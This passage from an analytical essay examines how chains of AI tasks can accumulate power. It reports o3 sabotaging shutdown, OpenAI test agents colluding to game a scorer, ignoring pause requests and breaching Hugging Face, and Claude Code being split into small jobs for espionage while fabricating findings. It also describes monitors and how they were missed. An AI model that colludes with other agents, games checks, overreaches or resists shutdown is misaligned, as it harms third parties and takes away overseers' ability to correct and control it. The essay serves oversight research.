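AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research is directed by software. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic reported in September 2026, based on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude reached that level for 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did not work fully autonomously in any measured area.

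Anthropic had its own models rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so the rating has the same weakness as the shop's manager. The word "leads" also suggests more than the scale supports. At AL4, a person still requests the work in a written prompt, though the job is larger. Only at AL5 would the software find a problem and decide what work it calls for.

OpenAI said in the same month that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Its figures show that high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That measure could miss a change in who makes the decisions, because planning would still be a small share of the text if software made all of them. "Train the larger model next" is five words, but the code to do it may take thousands of lines.

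A better measure would compare the choices themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports such a comparison, in which Claude's choice of the next research step beat the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Gaugr's company blog adds that the comparison used moments when the human had chosen poorly. Beating a poor choice is much easier than choosing well in general, so the rise between the two dates is more informative than either figure.

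METR spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

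If the estimate is roughly right, a company can speed up a great deal without letting software choose the next task, because each model helps build its successor while people still write the requests.

At Anthropic, the default for single actions has already largely reversed, and they now go ahead unless software blocks them. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks all their actions before they take effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. Anthropic designed the monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which a reviewer of single requests would miss.

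Anthropic also has a threshold somewhat like a stopping test, set at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Crossing it calls for stronger precautions but doesn't by itself end the work. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In August it reported that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

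On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and not on current ones. A day earlier, the company had published a judgement, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Deciding early, on a forecast, is the cautious way to use such a test. But two sets of experts with unusual access had disagreed about whether the company had met the threshold. An owner who asks her own software whether her business is now too big should expect a less reliable answer.

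### Whose aim it is

When an owner tells software to "expand the business" and leaves it to choose the tasks, the software may be only an *administrator* of that aim, working out tasks from an instruction that someone else can change. Or it may have become a *holder* of the aim, which would keep pursuing it after she withdrew it. Both would do the same things while she was away, so she couldn't work out which she has even from a thousand consecutive tasks aimed at growth.

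An administrator and a holder behave differently when she changes her mind. An administrator told to stop at two depots stops at two. A holder has a reason to resist, as Omohundro's chess robot would resist learning checkers, and it might delay, argue, hide a lease or start a copy of itself elsewhere. She could test for this with little effort by cancelling a minor objective now and then, without warning, and checking whether the work actually stops.

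The agents in Project Vend behaved like administrators, but they deferred to people too readily. The manager dropped the onion contract when an employee mentioned the law. After an employee claimed without evidence that a large group had voted, the shopkeeper announced that a man named Mihir now headed the business, and Anthropic's staff had to take back control. Software that gives up an aim this readily is easy to stop, but the wrong person can also redirect it.

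Other tests are less comforting. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them that a shutdown was coming. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. The task was bounded, and the model may only have been trying to finish its problems, so the result doesn't show that it held an open-ended aim. But an owner who relies on being able to cancel an objective needs cancellation to work every time.

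An administrator can also outlast everyone who could change its instructions. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left a fortune for a school that would admit only poor white orphan boys. His trustees followed the will for more than a century, whatever they thought of it. The school admitted its first Black pupils in 1968, after a long court fight. If the owner of software with a standing objective dies, forgets the password or sells the company to people who don't know the agents are running, the software could be as persistent without wanting anything.

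The distinction matters most to outsiders who want the expansion to stop. If the delivery company's software has rented every loading bay near the market, a competition authority can order the owner to end the expansion. A new instruction from her is enough if the software is an administrator, but if it is a holder, the authority would also have to freeze the company's accounts and get the model's supplier to cut off access, probably before the software learned of the order.

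## Case reports in which limited tasks added up

Outsiders have already had to stop some chains of tasks, and three of these are documented well enough to show who chose the tasks, what was gained and how the chain ended. In the first, spies directed Claude through a long series of small jobs. In the second, agents that OpenAI was testing separately worked together to break into another company. The third involves software that recommends rents to competing landlords.

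### Spies who approved a few steps

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group divided the work.

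Human operators chose the targets. Software they had built then split each operation into small technical jobs, gave them to separate instances of Claude and issued further jobs based on the results. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators concealed what the work was for. Only their software kept track of the whole campaign, so the harm came from the combination of jobs, as in Spera's model.

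Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. People decided when to move from surveying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. In another, the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing two to six hours of work. If the shortest reviews followed the shortest jobs and the longest reviews followed the longest jobs, each minute of review covered 18 to 30 minutes of Claude's work. At that rate, one operator could have kept roughly 20 to 30 instances busy.

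Those reviews take up 3 to 5 per cent of the time, well below the 10 to 20 per cent of the effort that Anthropic attributes to humans. The rest of the human effort probably went into choosing targets, building the software and checking results, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the estimate. It also doesn't report how often the operators refused a step, so nobody can compare their refusal rate with that of ordinary Claude Code users, who reject 39 per cent of its plans.

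The operators had good reason to check Claude's work, because it frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the campaign failed against five targets in six. Errors clearly held the campaign back, but a spy can abandon the failed intrusions and concentrate on the successful ones, so a chain of tasks that usually fails may still be worth running.

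The sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organizations and contacted the authorities. This ended the group's known use of Claude, but the group had apparently already handed its access to some networks to other teams, so that access outlasted the agents that gained it. Anthropic published no orders from the group's superiors, so the open-ended aim is an inference, though a safe one, because intelligence services rarely stop seeking more information.

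Several security researchers doubted the account when it appeared. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned how the attackers could get such reliable work from models that other people find frustrating. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, thought the attackers had done nothing new. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces defenders would need to check its claims. Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools. Such tools have automated much of an intruder's work for years, so the share credited to AI depends on what counts as a task. Anthropic also recommends Claude for cyber defence in the same document, which gives it a commercial reason to present the model as powerful. These objections cast more doubt on the figure of 80 to 90 per cent than on the description of who decided what, although Anthropic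 is the only source for both.

### Test agents that abandoned their tasks

In July 2026, agents from an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI wanted them to do this. The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a piece of software to break into through one specified flaw. The agent had to retrieve a hidden code to prove it had succeeded. It had a fixed budget and was meant to work alone, so each job fits the definition of a bounded task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents.

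Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

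Most of the agents on the board had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. Submitting these would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's automatic scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its code. But some agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check. They spent days looking for ways to deceive it, which did not improve their scores. Bostrom's agent that keeps counting its 32 paperclips has the same difficulty, since it has already succeeded but is not sure.

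METR used AI to classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
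| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) calls the attack an offshoot of the agents' joint effort to cheat. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. As in the hide-and-seek experiment, a short-term goal was enough to make control over other things useful.

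The agents also did things that their own tasks gave them no reason to do. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then organized hundreds of others, and METR estimates that it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to the newcomer. Agents running out of budget volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own attempts, and some arranged for information to reach the board after their runs had ended.

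These agents valued what happened after their own tasks, even though the benefit went to others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent doing a bounded task places no value on what follows. OpenAI trains some of its models to work in groups and believes the unauthorized cooperation grew out of that training. If so, dividing work among many agents may itself make each one less likely to stay within its own task.

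METR judged that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. However, METR had difficulty telling how much of the coordination helped, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period it studied. The agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI described the group as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

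### Approval by fellow agents

The agents developed their own approval system, sending each other messages to hold, go ahead or stop. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Another announced a risky step and gave the rest about 40 seconds to object, and none did. One veto worked, when an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset and another refused on ethical grounds. But the approvers were taking part in the same attack, so they mostly corrected tactics.

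Some agents declined to take part, but this did little to stop the attack because hundreds of others could do the same work. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR scanned all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

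People at OpenAI had a chance to intervene between rounds of work. In late May, one team had seen an agent using a message board. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team blocked one of the agents' routes to greater access and rebuilt the service, which also erased the board. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. The response leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several such warning signs.

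The agents had a new message board within about a day. A careful approver would normally delete what earlier tasks had left behind, but here deletion achieved very little because the new agents could rediscover the method. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Complex cheating had also increased, and the training had reinforced it. Part of what carried over between rounds was therefore in the model, so clearing the message board could not remove it.

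The attack slowed before anyone deliberately stopped it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents quit at the same moment, including every main coordinator that METR identified, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Other agents then got further into OpenAI's own systems until a security alert on 19 July, after which the company began stopping the runs.

By then, agents had gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and to an OpenAI research cluster, along with some private data. This gave them a lot of power, in the sense of having options, though they had made little use of it when they lost it. A few weeks earlier, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found that agents routinely deceived or overreached on hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to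 gain long-term power. The breach is mostly consistent with that finding, because the agents wanted access to improve their scores. But OpenAI also describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected credentials and access because the group might find them useful. In such cases it is hard to tell from outside whether the access is a short-term means or a long-term one.

The evidence calls for caution because METR left most of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR says this model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and that it can't rule out deliberate deception. METR did not have time to check the motives in the table carefully. OpenAI could redact the findings, although METR says the redactions removed nothing else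 important to its conclusions. OpenAI says its usual monitoring, which it had not applied to this test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it bases this claim on rerunning the monitors on events it already understood.

### Rents that moved together

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that helps landlords set rents. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. Each day the software recommends a rent for each type of apartment in a building and a price for individual units, according to the Associated Press' *New limits for a rent algorithm that prosecutors say let landlords* (2025). Each recommendation is a very limited task, and no agent in this case plans anything.

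The alleged harm came from features that RealPage's rent recommendations shared. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the allegations and the proposed settlement. According to the complaint, the software drew on competing landlords' confidential data, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Built-in rules called "guardrails" allegedly overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents above a competitive level. The department also alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the design would align the landlords' prices, and that RealPage used its data to monopolize the market for such software.

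An invented example shows why aligned rents would matter. Two neighbouring buildings each have 100 apartments let at $1,000 a month. If one raises its rent to $1,050 and loses eight tenants to the other, its income falls from $100,000 to $96,600. If both raise their rents and each loses only two tenants, each receives $102,900. The software can produce this gain without planning beyond the next rent, as long as the two rents move together. Drexler's argument that services will not merge into one actor relies partly on rivals ordering them for opposed purposes. If the allegations are right, the rivals' shared supplier removed some of that opposition.

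Landlords' staff could accept a recommendation or override it, and the software could also accept recommendations automatically within set limits. Estimates of how often staff accepted them differ widely. In 2022 former RealPage employees told ProPublica, an investigative news organization, that landlords adopted as many as 90 per cent of the suggestions, while RealPage has called the allegations about acceptance exaggerated. Even a diligent employee would have checked only whether the rent suited the building. Nobody was responsible for checking how the recommendations affected rents across the city, and the tenants, who had the most reason to object, had no part in approving them.

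RealPage and the department proposed a settlement in November 2025. The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, apart from narrow exceptions. RealPage may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases, but those models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state. Landlords must be free to reject any recommendation, and each must set its own limits for automatic acceptance. If the software caps price cuts, it must cap increases in the same way. The settlement also provides for a monitor to serve for three years, and RealPage agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them.

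The settlement lets the recommendations continue but restricts what one landlord's leases can contribute to another's rent. This remedy is more precise than ending the tasks, but somebody must identify every route by which the results of one task reach the next. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asked the department to explain how each term would prevent RealPage from coordinating data exchange and setting common pricing rules. That is a fair question, because landlords who use the same rules on separate data could still raise rents together.

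No court has found that the software raised rents unlawfully. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage includes neither financial penalties nor findings of wrongdoing (Baker McKenzie, *United States DOJ settles RealPage case*, 2025). The department has since settled with several of the landlords, including Willow Bridge in July 2026. Companies settle for many reasons, such as avoiding the cost of a trial, so these agreements are little evidence either way about whether the allegations are true. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers used an economic model to estimate that the software cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month. The administration that published the estimate was also suing RealPage.

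### The cases side by side

| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face breach | Rent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the open-ended aim | A state-backed group, by inference | No human principal; agents with separate tasks took up a shared project | Landlords and RealPage, each seeking revenue |
| Size of each task | A technical job within a few hours' work | One hacking problem, sometimes lasting days | One rent for one apartment or apartment type |
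| Who chose the next task | The operators' software, with human approval at a few points | The agents, for themselves and for one another | A daily routine; staff or an automatic setting accepted the result |
| Power gained | Entry to a handful of organizations and their data | Administrator-level access to systems at two companies | Allegedly, higher rents for landlords and control of the software market for RealPage |
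| What ended it | Anthropic banned the accounts | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, then both companies cut off the rest | The settlement limits shared data, but the recommendations continue |

The espionage campaign comes closest to an owner commissioning one bounded task after another, but it is also the least documented case. The breach supports a different worry. OpenAI was only trying to measure what its models could do, and the power-seeking came from agents that left their tasks. An owner with modest aims could therefore still end up with a chain that gathers access, if her agents can communicate and some of their tasks are impossible. The RealPage case has many principals, each of which may have wanted only a good price for its own building. If the allegations are true, market power emerged because one supplier connected their decisions.

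In each case the people who intervened came from outside the chain of tasks or held a different position from those directing it. Anthropic could ban the spies because it supplied the model. The Justice Department had no part in setting rents. At OpenAI, the evaluators had approved a restart days before the breach, and security staff responding to an alert later uncovered the agents' activity.

### Chains that never became cases

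These case reports don't show how often chains of tasks lead to a gain in power. A case is reported when something goes wrong, somebody notices, and an organization with the records publishes an account. Chains that run out of money, drift from their objective, or finish their work and stop are rarely reported, so the three published cases could have come from a thousand chains or a billion.

Two of the cases include partial counts. GTG-1002 got into a handful of its roughly 30 targets. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" suggests, the 1,200 that used the message board were 6 per cent of them. But METR can't say how the others dealt with impossible tasks, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that METR read and chose most of them by searching for agents that had used the board. Many of the others may have given up. OpenAI describes such communication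 during training as rare, but doesn't say how rare. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and count them.

Case reports also overrepresent chains of tasks that break rules. A delivery company that lawfully acquires depots, contracts and customer data leaves invoices and leases, but no incident report. Such ordinary growth probably accounts for most of what principals with open-ended aims do, and these cases reveal very little about it. The RealPage case comes closest, and much of what the public knows about how the software worked came from investigative reporting and a federal lawsuit.

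The cases also cannot show what would have happened without the software, because none of the three includes a similar person or organization that worked without such a chain of tasks. State-backed groups broke into companies and ministries long before they had Claude, and GTG-1002 might have reached some of the same targets with more staff and more time. Landlords raise rents when apartments are scarce, whatever tools they use.
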